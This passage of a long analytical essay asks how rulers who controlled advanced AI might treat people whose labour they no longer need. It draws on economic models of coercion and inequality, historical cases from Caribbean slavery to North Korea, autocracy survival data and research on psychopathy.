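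Manual labourers would probably be in more danger than engineers. A coerced worker has a reason not to learn skills that make her more valuable to her employer, because he would then use more force. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this is why coercion has been less common in work that depends on such skills. Drago and Laine think that robotics may lag behind other AI, which could leave people doing physical work for a time. Workers cannot organise in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, but a few thousand engineers who kept the power on could threaten to strike.

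### Rulers who live on AI income

Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine draw a comparison with oil states, and they apply it to companies as well as governments. They argue that if AI did all the work, neither would have a financial reason to look after ordinary people. They call this the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have more poverty and slower growth than countries with more varied economies.

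Drago and Laine propose tax revenue as a warning sign. In 2022, taxes on companies made up an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If other governments came to depend on AI companies as much as these two depend on oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

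Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse, partly because AI could replace the guards that an oil state still needs. Oil also runs out, which gives even a selfish ruler some reason to develop the rest of the economy, whereas AI would keep improving. Drago and Laine reply to the objection that people will always want humans for some jobs, such as teaching. Parents may well prefer a human teacher, but they need money to pay one, and a government that gains nothing from educated citizens has no financial reason to fund the school.

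Some resource-rich states have treated their citizens well, so the analogy does not show that everyone outside the elite would be poor. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that the policies of rulers in oil states depend on the threats they see to their own survival. On that account, a ruler who no longer needs people's work may still share wealth with them out of fear, though a ruler with a loyal robot army would have less to fear.

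Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues developed, gives another reason to expect neglect. It assumes that leaders want to stay in office and need a group of supporters, the winning coalition, to do so. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend. If he needs 1,000 supporters, he can give each $1 million. If he needs 10 million, he can give each only $100, and they would be better off if he spent the money on clean water worth $500 to each. Rulers with small coalitions therefore tend to hand out private rewards, and those with large ones to provide public goods, which benefit everybody. AI that replaced soldiers and officials would shrink the coalition.

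Political scientists disagree about how well the evidence supports this theory. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, repeated the theory's main statistical tests with a corrected method and reported that the most important findings "do not survive". They argued that coalition size had looked important partly because it is correlated with democracy. The theory's originators accepted the criticism of their method but maintained that coalition size predicts what governments provide.

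Even if they are right, the theory is little help in predicting what a ruler who needs nobody would do. A dictator who must satisfy 1,000 generals has to spend money on them, which leaves less for the public. If he had no generals to satisfy, whether he spent that money on palaces or hospitals would depend only on what he wanted, because neither choice would endanger his position.

### How much rulers could take, and what generosity would cost

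Rulers have always faced a limit on what they could take from everyone else, because people who fall below subsistence eventually die. *Pre-Industrial Inequality* (Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson, 2011) calculates how unequal a society can become before it reaches this limit. It measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and approaches 1 if one person has all the income.

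In one example, a society has 100 people and each needs 10 units to live. If total income is 1,050, keeping 99 people at subsistence takes 990, leaving at most 60 for the ruler. The Gini coefficient is only 0.047, although the ruler has taken all he can. If total income rises to 2,000, he can take 1,010, and the coefficient rises to 0.495.

In general, let *s* be subsistence, *a* the mean income divided by subsistence, and ε the share of people in the elite. When everyone else receives *s*, the average member of the elite receives *s* + *s*(*a* − 1)/ε. With two groups, the Gini coefficient is the difference between their incomes, multiplied by the population share of each and divided by the mean income *as*:

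G = [s(a − 1)/ε] × ε(1 − ε) ÷ as = (1 − ε)(a − 1)/a.

As the elite shrinks towards a single person in a large society, ε approaches zero and the highest feasible Gini coefficient approaches (*a* − 1)/*a*. Milanovic and colleagues call this limit the inequality possibility frontier. The table below shows this limit and the cost of supporting everyone for societies of different wealth.

| Mean income as a multiple of subsistence (*a*) | Highest feasible Gini coefficient | Share of income needed to keep everyone at subsistence | Share needed to give everyone ten times subsistence |
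|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | Impossible |
| 10 | 0.9 | 10% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.1% | 1% |

However rich a society becomes, its rulers can leave everyone else with just enough to live on, and the richer it is, the more unequal it can be. But greater wealth also lets rulers be generous with a smaller share of total income. If average income were a thousand times subsistence, they could give everybody ten times subsistence for 1% of total income and keep the rest.

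Milanovic and colleagues set subsistence at $300 a year in 1990 prices. Ten times that is $3,000, a little less than average income in a middle-ranking country in 2000. Average income in the United States that year was about 78 times subsistence, and giving everyone that much would take around 8% of income in the thousandfold economy.

The Gini coefficient would hardly change if rulers chose to do any of this. If average income is *a* times subsistence and everyone outside a tiny elite receives *k* times subsistence, the coefficient is (*a* − *k*)/*a*. With *a* = 1,000, it is 0.999 if people are barely surviving and 0.99 if they have ten times as much. Extreme inequality is compatible with both misery and moderate comfort, so anyone assessing how the ruled live would have to look at their incomes directly.

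Rulers in the past took a large share of what was available. Across 28 pre-industrial societies, from the Roman Empire to British India, inequality averaged 76.8% of the feasible maximum, compared with 44% in the modern countries on the same territories. Colonial Mexico and Mughal India exceeded 100%. Milanovic and colleagues think this could be measurement error, but add that some people in these notoriously exploitative societies may have lived below subsistence for a time, and that some probably died as a result.

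The fall from 77% to 44% offers little reassurance that rulers would take a smaller share if AI made societies richer. Part of the fall is arithmetic, because when *a* rises and the Gini coefficient stays the same, the feasible maximum goes up and the ratio comes down. People in the richer countries also had valuable labour and, in many cases, votes. Milanovic and colleagues mention the risk of rebellion and the cost of policing as reasons elites do not take everything, and AI could reduce both.

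AI could also remove this limit on inequality. The frontier is based on the assumption that a ruler who took everything would soon be alone, and his society would cease to exist. That was true when people grew the food, but if machines grew it, a ruler could take everything, outlive everyone else and still be rich. The highest possible Gini coefficient would then no longer depend on keeping other people alive.

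### What stays scarce when goods are abundant

The cost of generosity also depends on prices, which an AI economy could change greatly. Drago and Laine expect land, energy and computing power to keep their value, because powerful people could use them to get more of whatever they want. If machines' demand for land and energy raised the cost of subsistence tenfold, a society with an income of a thousand times subsistence would have only a hundred times subsistence. Giving everyone ten times subsistence would then take 10% of income instead of 1%.

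How much this matters depends on how hard the rulers are competing. In a simple example, two rival blocs start at the same size and each grow by 30% a year when they reinvest everything they produce. If one gives 1% of its output to its people and its growth falls in proportion, it grows by 29.7% a year and is about 9% smaller than its rival after 40 years. If it gives away 10%, it is about 61% smaller. A bloc could probably survive the first gap, but the second might make it lose a war. Competition is therefore most dangerous to the ruled when meeting their needs takes a large share of output.

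In an essay from *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine use the history of weapons to show how competition can limit a state's choices. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could have bronze weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield and society. Iron later allowed states to arm many more people, and power spread. Drago and Laine worry that AI will resemble bronze. They concede that abundance might keep people alive and well off even after they lose much of their power, but point out that neither competition nor greed has a natural stopping point.

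A ruler without serious rivals might still fight over positional goods, whose value depends on having more than others do, such as being the richest person in the world or owning the finest stretch of coast. Economic growth cannot make these goods plentiful, because only one person can hold each top position.

Much of this rivalry would not affect ordinary people. Two rulers competing to build the larger palace on the Moon need not starve anyone. If they both want the same coast, its residents may lose their homes, a serious harm but much less so than losing the means to live. The danger is greater if the contest uses up energy or farmland that people depend on, because positional rivals each want more than the other and so never have enough.

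Rulers may also want to stand above their own subjects, but they could do this without impoverishing them. Suppose a world has eight billion people, average income is a thousand times subsistence, and a single ruler keeps whatever the others do not receive. If he leaves them at subsistence, he has about 8 trillion times as much as each of them. Giving them ten times as much would take less than 1% of his income and still leave him with about 790 billion times as much as each of them. This would not matter to a ruler who wants only to be first, but a ruler who wants his subjects to be visibly poor or humiliated would lose by being generous, however much the economy grew.

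### Whether secure rulers would stop repressing people

Preventing revolt is the material motive that AI seems least likely to remove, since people who have lost their work and property would have good reason to rebel. *Leader Survival, Revolutions, and the Nature of Government Finance* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2010) explains that leaders can respond to this threat by providing more public goods to buy off potential rebels, or by restricting freedoms that help rebels organise, such as free assembly and a free press. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that the choice depends partly on where a government gets its revenue. One likely reason is that restricting communication makes workers less productive. This reduces revenue if the government taxes their work, but would cost it very little if machines produced its income.

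Even if generosity costs little, a wholly selfish ruler would choose surveillance if it worked just as well and cost less. For example, keeping everyone at subsistence in the thousandfold economy takes 0.1% of income, so the ruler would choose automated surveillance if it took 0.05%.

Optimists reply that a ruler who could never lose power would need neither method and might leave people alone. The argument has some force, but whether he represses people also depends on how much he values power and what repression costs him. Suppose that holding power is worth *V* to a selfish ruler, and that repression costs him *C* a year and lowers the yearly chance of overthrow by *d*. He represses people if *dV* is greater than *C*. If repression lowers the chance from 2% to 1%, *d* is 1 percentage point. If a robot army has already brought the chance down to 0.02% and repression would halve it, *d*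 is only 0.01 percentage points, so repression is worth a hundredth as much to him.

But AI could also change the other two quantities. Power over an AI economy might be worth far more than power over a present-day country, and automated surveillance might cost far less than human informers. A hundredfold rise in *V* would cancel the fall in *d*, and any fall in *C* would then give the ruler a stronger reason to repress people than before. Only a ruler whose risk was zero, or who believed it was, would have no such reason.

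Whether a secure ruler would ease repression also depends on what makes him secure. A ruler whose robot army could defeat any uprising might permit free speech because speech could not hurt him, but one who is safe only because his surveillance detects every conspiracy cannot end the surveillance without losing that safety.

The evidence on long-serving leaders is discouraging. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita found that the longer leaders stay in power, the fewer public goods and freedoms they provide, and the larger the share of private rewards in what they do provide. Their theory also implies that the danger of a coup or an uprising declines over time. If so, leaders have tended to allow less freedom as they became safer. This does not show that they became more violent, and no leader has ever been safe in the way the optimists imagine.

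A new regime would start out insecure. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2023) found that which way institutions change depends on whether the masses or the elites pose the greater threat to a leader. When both threats are high, leaders have to gamble on which is worse, and institutions become very volatile. People who had just seized power with AI might face both threats, from rival insiders and from millions of newly unemployed people.

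Effective repression may involve little visible violence. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a worker stays because of what would happen if she left, so the employer may never have to carry out the threat. They also note that in standard models, an employer who can see everything punishes nobody, because everyone knows that disobedience would fail. Prisons might therefore be almost empty under perfect surveillance. People would suffer less pain than under a tyranny that monitored them less well, but a low rate of punishment would not show that they were free or content.

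### What rulers want

These models assume that the people in charge have few motives. Domar's landowner and Acemoglu and Wolitzky's employer want profit, and the leaders in selectorate theory want to stay in office. The inequality possibility frontier describes how much an elite could take and assumes nothing about what it wants. None of the models includes a ruler who likes people, hates them or wants to convert them.

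That omission did less harm when rulers needed workers and soldiers, because practical needs kept their behaviour within certain limits. Once those needs disappear, even a small amount of goodwill or spite could decide how billions of people live. Suppose a ruler's satisfaction is

ln(a − k) + w ln(k),

where *k* is what each subject receives, *a* − *k* is what the ruler keeps per head, both as multiples of subsistence, and *w* is the weight he gives to his subjects' prosperity. The logarithms mean that each doubling brings the same extra satisfaction, so additional wealth matters less and less to him. He does best by choosing *k* = *wa*/(1 + *w*).

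If *w* is 0.01, the ruler cares about all his subjects together a hundredth as much as he cares about himself. In a society at twice subsistence, he would give each of them 2% of what they need to live, which is too little to survive. If economic growth raised the society to a thousand times subsistence, he would give each of them almost ten times what they need, even though he cared about them no more than before.

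The result depends on extra wealth being worth less to him as he grows richer. If every extra unit is worth as much as the last, perhaps because he wants to fill the galaxy with monuments, the first term becomes *a* − *k*, and his best choice is *k* = *w*. He would then give each subject 1% of subsistence however rich he is. If *w* is zero, he gives nothing in either case, and if *w* is negative, he is willing to spend wealth to make people worse off.

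Economic models cannot determine the value of *w*, but they affect what one should expect from a merely indifferent ruler. Once labour is worthless and revolt is impossible, such a ruler would gain nothing from governing people harshly. He might let them starve if they occupied land he wanted, or ignore them if they did not. Under full automation, a coercive hierarchy would last only if rulers still feared their subjects or wanted something from them that machines could not provide.

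## The historical record of unchecked rule

Economic models leave open what rulers would want once they no longer needed anyone's work, but historians can examine how rulers have treated people who could not remove them. Some of these rulers wanted labour, land or goods, others wanted to remake society, and some mainly wanted to stay in power. The cases below help explain why unchecked rulers do harm, but they cannot show how many do, because they are among the worst on record.

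### Forced labour

By 1807, when Britain banned the import of enslaved people into its colonies, traders had taken roughly 2.6 million people to British America, according to *Interdisciplinary approach to the demography of Jamaica*. The great majority went to the Caribbean, and most worked on plantations. Yet only about 670,000 enslaved people were living in Britain's Caribbean colonies when emancipation began in 1834. Fewer than 400,000 Africans landed in what became the United States, but nearly four million enslaved people lived there by 1860.

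Deaths exceeded births among enslaved people in the Caribbean. *Medical Statistics*, an 1837 journal notice summarising figures collected by A. M. Tulloch, reported that about 28 in every thousand enslaved people died each year, compared with about 20 per thousand people in Britain. Among adults, men died at nearly twice the rate of women. The notice attributed the population decline almost entirely to deaths rather than a lack of births, and denied that slavery was the cause.

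Later historians have challenged both claims. Klein and Engerman (1978), in *Fertility Differentials between Slaves in the United States and the British West Indies*, showed that low birth rates also mattered. In *The Demographic Cost of Sugar* (2000), Michael Tadman found that enslaved populations also failed to replace themselves on Louisiana's sugar estates, though they grew elsewhere in the American South. Sugar planters preferred to buy men and worked people exceptionally hard at harvest. Tulloch's figures are useful evidence of how many people died, but the notice's defence of slavery does not fit this pattern.

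The planters' motive was profit. While slave ships kept arriving, a planter could buy an adult for less than it cost to raise a child, so he lost little by working people to death. After 1807 he could no longer replace them so easily, and many planters began to reward mothers and give pregnant women lighter work. This suggests that planters responded to incentives, as the model of labour coercion predicts, but the change was too small to stop the enslaved population from declining. In Jamaica, which the 1837 notice described as a possible exception, it fell from about 346,000 in 1817 to 311,000 in 1834.

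Russian landlords had a similar motive but could not import replacements. A legal code of 1649 bound peasants to their lords' estates, and about 23 million people were still privately owned serfs when Tsar Alexander II abolished serfdom in 1861. Serfs lived in their own households and farmed plots for themselves, and in return they owed the landlord labour or cash. Their death rates were far lower than those of enslaved people in the Caribbean.

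Steven Hoch's *Serfdom and Social Control in Russia* (1986) draws on the records of one large estate, Petrovskoe. Its serfs ate fairly well by the standards of the time, but its managers flogged most of the adult men within about two years. Serfs on other estates may have fared better or worse. In *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (2018), Markevich and Zhuravskaya compared provinces with more and fewer serfs and found that abolition raised farm output and improved peasants' nutrition, so serfdom had been making people poorer as well as less free.

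A system that exists for profit can also protect the few owners who enjoy hurting people. In 1768 a court convicted the noblewoman Darya Saltykova of killing 38 of her serfs, after officials had ignored complaints against her for years. She seems to have been exceptional, but nobody knows how many less extreme cases never reached a court.

### Taking what people have

King Leopold II of Belgium personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. His officials, and companies he granted territory to, ordered villages to collect wild rubber. They held women hostage until the men delivered it, and soldiers killed or mutilated people in villages that fell short. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, so estimates of the loss range from one or two million people to more than ten million. Adam Hochschild, in *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), favours about ten million, or half the population.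 These estimates include killings, deaths from disease and hunger, and children who were never born.

Demand for rubber rose steeply in the 1890s, when manufacturers began to make pneumatic tyres, and villages faced greater demands and more harm as a result. Leopold spent much of the profit on grand buildings in Belgium. Lowes and Montero (2021), in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, found that people in the former rubber concessions were still poorer, less educated and less healthy than people just outside them.

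Leopold was also the constitutional monarch of Belgium, where he had to work with an elected parliament. He ruled two populations at the same time and treated them very differently. In a debate with Seth Herd, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, the pseudonymous writer cousin_it concludes from this contrast that abuse depends mostly on the difference in power and hardly at all on other details of the ruler's situation.

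The comparison is useful because it holds the ruler's character constant, but accountability wasn't the only thing that differed. The Congolese were also foreign to Leopold, of another race, and thousands of miles away in a country he never visited. They lived among vines whose rubber he could sell, which gave him a reason to commit the abuses that his lack of accountability allowed.

A ruler backed by AI might not need anyone else's labour. For that situation, cousin_it instead draws a comparison with Native Americans, whose labour the early United States did not need. In *An American Genocide* (2016), Benjamin Madley describes how California's Indigenous population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in 1873. Disease, hunger and displacement caused many of the deaths, but Madley also documented at least 9,000 killings by soldiers, militias and vigilantes. Some Californians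 exploited Indigenous workers, but many more wanted the land and treated the people living on it as an obstacle.

The treatment of Native Californians is a better guide to a fully automated economy than any plantation, because being of no use to the powerful did not protect them. It also shows that elections protect only people who can vote in them. The United States was a democracy for the settlers, and its elected officials paid for some of the militia campaigns against Native Californians.

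### Ideology and error

The Great Leap Forward, the deadliest case, had little to do with enriching the ruler. Mao Zedong launched it in 1958 to industrialise China within a few years by merging farms into huge communes and moving peasants into projects such as backyard steelmaking. The famine that followed lasted until about 1962. Low estimates of the death toll are around 15 million. Yang Jisheng estimates 36 million in *Tombstone*, and Frank Dikötter estimates at least 45 million in *Mao's Great Famine* (2010). China had about 650 million people, so these estimates amount to 2% to 7% of the population.

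Meng, Qian and Yared calculated in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015) that China still produced enough food in 1959 to prevent mass starvation. They found that death rates were higher in places that grew more food per person, the opposite of what a crop failure alone would cause. The state had fixed its grain quotas in advance and could not adjust them when harvests fell short, so it took too much from the most productive areas. Local officials made this worse by exaggerating their harvests.

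In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd argues that most deaths under dictators came from bad information and incompetence, and that an honest artificial superintelligence (ASI) would eliminate both. He gives the example of a Soviet regional party chief who promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, and slaughtered so many animals to do it that he crippled production for years.

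Better information would surely have saved many lives in China, but Mao's ignorance was partly his own doing. When his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward in the summer of 1959, Mao dismissed him and began a purge of people who shared his doubts. The worst year of the famine followed. An accurate AI adviser would help only a ruler willing to listen, and a ruler who punishes ministers for bad news could tell the AI to stop delivering it. Officials also used violence to enforce the policy. Dikötter estimates that they beat or tortured at least 2.5 million people to death, though his totals are at the high end of the range of estimates.

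Millions of Indians died in famines under British rule, the last in Bengal in 1943, and cousin_it notes that such famines stopped after independence. The economist Amartya Sen argues that this is because elected governments facing a free press cannot risk ignoring mass starvation. He also points out that ordinary malnutrition kept killing huge numbers of Indians without causing a political crisis. Accountability seems better at preventing sudden disasters than at ending chronic poverty.

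The communist Khmer Rouge, led by Pol Pot, ruled Cambodia from April 1975 to January 1979. They emptied the cities, abolished money, forced the population into farm labour and killed people they considered enemies. Estimates of the death toll run from 741,000 to 3.3 million. In *The boundaries of genocide*, Heuveline (2015) tried to establish how much of that range is credible.

He estimates excess deaths by taking the population before the regime, adding births and immigrants, subtracting emigrants and the deaths that would have happened anyway, and comparing the result with the number of people alive afterwards. Suppose a province had 100,000 people, then 12,000 births, 6,000 expected deaths and 2,000 departures. It should now have 104,000 people. If a count finds 85,000, the missing 19,000 are excess deaths.

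None of these quantities is known exactly for Cambodia, so Heuveline varied them all within plausible limits. The Cambodia Daily's *Expert Has New Numbers on Deaths Under KR* reports that he used 10,000 combinations of 47 variables. His median estimate was 1.9 million excess deaths, or 21% of the population at risk, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 2.8 million. A demographer working for the tribunal that tried Khmer Rouge leaders had earlier estimated 1.75 to 2.2 million, which is within that interval.

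80,000 Hours cites the Khmer Rouge as an example of unchecked power and says they murdered a quarter of all Cambodians. The proportion is plausible, but it includes many deaths that were not direct killings. Estimates of violent deaths range from roughly 100,000 to 1.1 million. Most of the other victims died of hunger, exhaustion and untreated disease after the regime destroyed the country's medical system and much of its food production.

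Greed explains very little of what the Khmer Rouge did. Killing doctors and starving farmers made Cambodia poorer and weaker, and it lost a war to Vietnam within four years. The leaders wanted a purified peasant society, and they were also afraid. They targeted the relatives of suspected enemies and tortured and executed thousands of their own party members. If they had been more secure, they might have purged fewer people, but they would still have wanted to abolish city life.

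### Staying in power: North Korea

North Korea is the closest modern example of lasting total control. The Kim family has ruled it since 1948 and has passed power from father to son twice. The government controls travel, restricts foreign media and assigns families a hereditary political status that affects their jobs, housing and education. In 2014, a United Nations commission of inquiry estimated that political prison camps held between 80,000 and 120,000 people, out of a population of about 25 million.

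A famine in the 1990s killed many more people than the camps held. Some early estimates reached three million or more, but those relied heavily on refugees from the worst-hit areas. *The North Korean Famine and Its Demographic Impact* (Goodkind and West, 2001) estimated 600,000 to one million deaths. *Demographic Changes in North Korea* (Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek, 2012) used later census data and lowered the estimate to between 240,000 and 420,000. Severe floods and the end of Soviet aid contributed, but the government had also kept to a farming system that depended on imported fuel, and it fed the army and the capital first.

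Average conditions in North Korea are better than the camps and the famine might suggest. The UN puts life expectancy at about 73, some ten years below South Korea's and similar to that of many middle-income countries, though it also estimates that more than two-fifths of the population is undernourished. Independent researchers cannot ask a random sample of North Koreans how they feel about their lives, so average welfare under the most complete tyranny available for study is largely unknown.

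The evidence suggests that the North Korean regime's main motive is to stay in power. It has let private markets grow when it needed them to feed people and has tightened control when it feared outside influence. It has not become more lenient after three generations in power, even with nuclear weapons. This is only weak evidence against the idea that security brings leniency, because Kim Jong Un has never been truly secure. He had his uncle executed in 2013, and his half-brother died in 2017 in a poisoning that South Korea and the United States blamed on his government.

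### Rulers who live on oil

Of existing economies, those of oil states come closest to one in which the government does not depend on its people's work. Norway is the usual hopeful example. It found a large offshore oil field in 1969 and has saved much of the revenue in a public fund, now among the largest in the world. The government aims to spend only about 3% of the fund each year. Norwegians remain among the richest, healthiest and freest people anywhere.

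Norway was a working democracy long before it had oil. It had competent civil servants, a constitution from 1814, a government answerable to parliament from 1884 and votes for all adults from 1913. After it found oil, it still taxed its people and needed their work. Its citizens could therefore demand a share of the new wealth, and officials who stole it risked losing their jobs.

Equatorial Guinea had no such protection. Its first president, Francisco Macías Nguema, killed or drove into exile a large part of the population before his nephew, Teodoro Obiang, overthrew him in 1979. Oil companies made large discoveries in the 1990s, and output per head soon became one of the highest in Africa. Yet a 2006 household survey found that 77% of people lived below the national poverty line. A French court later convicted Obiang's son, the country's vice-president, of embezzlement after investigators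 traced a fortune in mansions and sports cars.

Qatar's citizens live very well, although their ruling family had no history of democracy either. They pay no income tax, receive free health care and education, and can usually find a government job. But only about one resident in ten is a citizen. Most of the others are migrant workers, and until 2020 most of them could not change jobs without their employer's permission. In 2021 Qatar introduced a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals a month, about $275, plus food and housing. The International Labour Organization counted 50 deaths and about 500 severe injuries from work accidents in Qatar in 2020.

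Migrants chose to go to Qatar, often to earn several times what they could at home, so they are not simply victims of a coercive hierarchy. They can also leave in a way that subjects of a world government could not. But the same rulers, with the same oil and gas, have been generous to citizens and much less so to migrants. Even small changes in people's options can matter. Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2016), in *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets*, found that migrants' earnings rose when the neighbouring United Arab Emirates made it easier for them to change employers.

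Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, argued that whether resource wealth helps a country depends on its existing institutions. They found that natural resources were associated with slower growth mainly in countries with weak property rights and rule of law. Political scientists disagree about whether oil also makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross argues in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil has helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980, though he finds little sign that it brings down established democracies. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for them to become less democratic as they grew more dependent on resources.

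Earlier institutions therefore explain much of the difference between Norway and Equatorial Guinea. They don't explain why Qatar's citizens do so much better than Equatorial Guinea's, since neither country had a strong parliament or independent courts. Qatar has far more oil and gas wealth per citizen, and its rulers come from a society in which leading families expect a share. In Equatorial Guinea, Obiang could rely on relatives and, for a time, on Moroccan guards. In each of these countries the ruler still needed some group of people, and that group generally did well.

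The comparison suggests that a country is more likely to share AI income if it already has strong courts, elections and a free press when that income arrives than if it tries to build them afterwards. But the hopeful evidence comes from very few countries. Norway's government has always needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so its history doesn't show whether its institutions would survive if it needed none of them.

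### How long autocracies last and how they end

Estimating how long an ordinary autocracy lasts requires data on more than the notorious cases. In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) recorded all 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They counted a regime as continuing as long as the same kind of group chose the leaders and set policy. Iran, for example, had one regime under the Shahs and has had another since the 1979 revolution, though each has had more than one ruler.

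The median regime lasted 14 years. Military regimes and personalist ones, in which a single person controls policy and appointments, lasted a median of eight years. Monarchies were the most durable, with about a 2% chance of collapse each year, compared with about 13% for military regimes. Individual dictators fell after about seven years on average, and in around half of those cases the regime survived.

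More than half of the autocratic regimes that collapsed gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than one in five regimes that fell to a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion became democracies, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through elections or rule changes made by insiders. Geddes and colleagues warn that this does not prove that peaceful change causes democracy, because regimes that give up power peacefully may differ in other ways.

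One-person rule, which AI might make permanent, has been among the least stable kinds of autocracy. It has also been dangerous for the ruler. Of the personalist dictators who lost office, 69% immediately went into exile, were imprisoned or were killed, compared with 37% of leaders of dominant-party regimes. Even when democracy followed, only 36% of personalist dictators avoided exile, prison and death. Such rulers have good reason to fight to keep power, and force played a part in removing more than 80% of their regimes.

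The figures are a limited guide to the present because the data stop in 2010, before AI surveillance spread. The researchers last updated the data in June 2014, according to QoG's *Autocratic Regime Data*. The figures also come from a world of competing states that relied on human soldiers, so they cannot provide a rate for a regime that has no rival states and does not need human soldiers.

### Whether past cruelty was instrumental

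Cruelty is instrumental when someone uses it to get something else, such as sugar or obedience. Herd argues that nearly all the suffering rulers have caused was of this kind. Serf owners, in his account, cared a little about their serfs but cared more about money, and treating serfs better would have cost them. He expects such reasons to disappear once AI makes generosity cheap and rebellion hopeless. (Herd also claims that secure power improves character, which is a separate, psychological argument.)

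Herd takes late Russian serfdom as his main historical example, and says he learned about the period entirely by asking AI models. Historians' work supports part of his account. Landlords mostly wanted income, and known sadists like Saltykova were rare. The other cases fit his account less consistently.

| Case | Estimated human cost | Main motive | Would wealth and security remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
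| British Caribbean slavery | Deaths exceeded births for generations | Profit from sugar | Probably, if machines did the work |
| Late Russian serfdom | Routine flogging, poorer nutrition | Labour and cash dues | Probably |
| Congo Free State | Population loss of one or two million to over ten million | Rubber income | Probably, unless rulers still competed for income |
| California, 1846–73 | Indigenous population down by about 120,000 | Land | Only if rulers stopped wanting the land |
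| Great Leap Forward | 15 to 45 million deaths | Ideology and false information | In part |
| Cambodia, 1975–79 | 1.2 to 2.8 million deaths | Ideology and fear of enemies | In part |
| North Korean famine | 240,000 to one million deaths | Staying in power | Only if security no longer required repression |

Profit explains the plantations, the serf estates and the Congo well, but it does not explain Cambodia, and it does not explain the Holocaust at all. Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews, including skilled workers whom its own war industries needed, and used scarce transport to do it. Herd writes that every historical example he has met was mainly pragmatic, which suggests that he has considered too few. The Holocaust was instrumental only in the sense that its perpetrators thought it served a goal. Almost all cruelty is instrumental in that sense, and abundance would not end it,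 because wealth does not satisfy a goal such as racial purity.

A commenter on Herd's essay makes a different objection, arguing that ordinary bad people are those who will do great harm to others for a small gain to themselves. By this argument, powerful people who hurt others only for profit or pleasure are dangerous, because they will always want something. Herd replies that profit would no longer matter to a ruler whose AI could produce anything.

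Suppose a ruler values other people's welfare at *w* times his own, so that he will harm someone if his gain is greater than *w* times the harm. A landlord who gains 10 units by doing 1,000 units of harm must have a *w* below 0.01. If AI wealth cuts his gain from the same act to 0.001 units, he will do it only if his *w* is below one in a million. Herd is right that under those conditions a trace of goodwill would be enough to stop him.

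But the commenter is right about gains that do not shrink as wealth grows, such as positional goods, worship, or seeing the whole world follow one religion. In the debate, cousin_it argues that competition between rulers would also keep material goods scarce, though Herd expects any such competition to be brief.

History limits how much goodwill we can assume rulers have. Leopold and the sugar planters must have given very little weight to the welfare of the people they used. But we can't tell from their behaviour whether that weight was very small or zero, because either would have led to the same cruelty when cruelty was profitable. This is the distinction that would matter most under AI abundance. The record also doesn't show how someone who gave slightly negative weight to others' welfare would behave when acting on it required no sacrifice.

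Every past ruler has been mortal, vulnerable to overthrow and dependent on human labour. These limits bias the evidence in both directions. Fear of overthrow led rulers to torture dissidents, but it also restrained some of them. Alexander II told his nobles in 1856 that it would be better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to be abolished from below. The need for workers drove planters to enslave people, but also gave them a reason to keep those people alive.

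Most of these regimes also ended or changed because of something outside the ruler's control. Belgium's parliament took the Congo from Leopold in 1908, after campaigners abroad exposed the abuses there. Vietnam's army drove out Pol Pot. Mao retreated from the Great Leap once the scale of the disaster became undeniable, but China dismantled his communes only after he died in 1976. If no parliament, foreign army or natural death could remove a ruler, he might make the same mistakes, and people would have to wait for him to change his mind.

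## Psychological evidence on who gains power and what it does to them

Historians can show that unchecked rulers have often been cruel, but not whether cruel people seek power or power makes people cruel. Leopold II may have been callous before he acquired the Congo, or may have grown callous while he owned it. If character matters most, choosing the right person to run an AI project could prevent a tyranny, but if power makes people cruel, a kind person in charge today might be dangerous in ten years. Psychologists try to separate the two explanations by measuring the personalities of people who rise to power, and by giving power to randomly chosen people and recording what they do with it.

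### How common the worst traits are

People with psychopathy feel little remorse or attachment to others, though they may be charming and seem normal. In *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021) combined 16 samples totaling 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5% of adults have psychopathy, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 7.9%.

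Estimates of how many adults are psychopaths depend heavily on the test. For the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, the standard test in prisons and courts, an assessor interviews the person, checks records and scores 20 items, some of them about crime. That test and its shorter versions put the share at 1.2%, while other methods, mostly self-report questionnaires, put it at 5.4%. The lower figure may leave out people careful enough to avoid a criminal record, who may be the most likely to reach power. The evidence also suggests that psychopathy is a matter of degree, so any percentage depends partly on where researchers set the cutoff.

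Workers in companies and other organisations had a psychopathy rate of 12.9%, compared with 1.9% in samples of the general community. This is weak evidence that psychopaths get ahead at work, because the 12.9% comes from only three samples totalling 668 people, its confidence interval runs from 3.2% to 24.7%, and many of the participants had little authority. One sample came from an Australian advertising agency, where nearly half the participants had low-level jobs, and another consisted of purchasing and supply professionals. Only the third sample, of 203 Americans, was made up entirely of managers and executives. University students also had a higher rate than the general community, at 8.1%, though they are not in positions of power.

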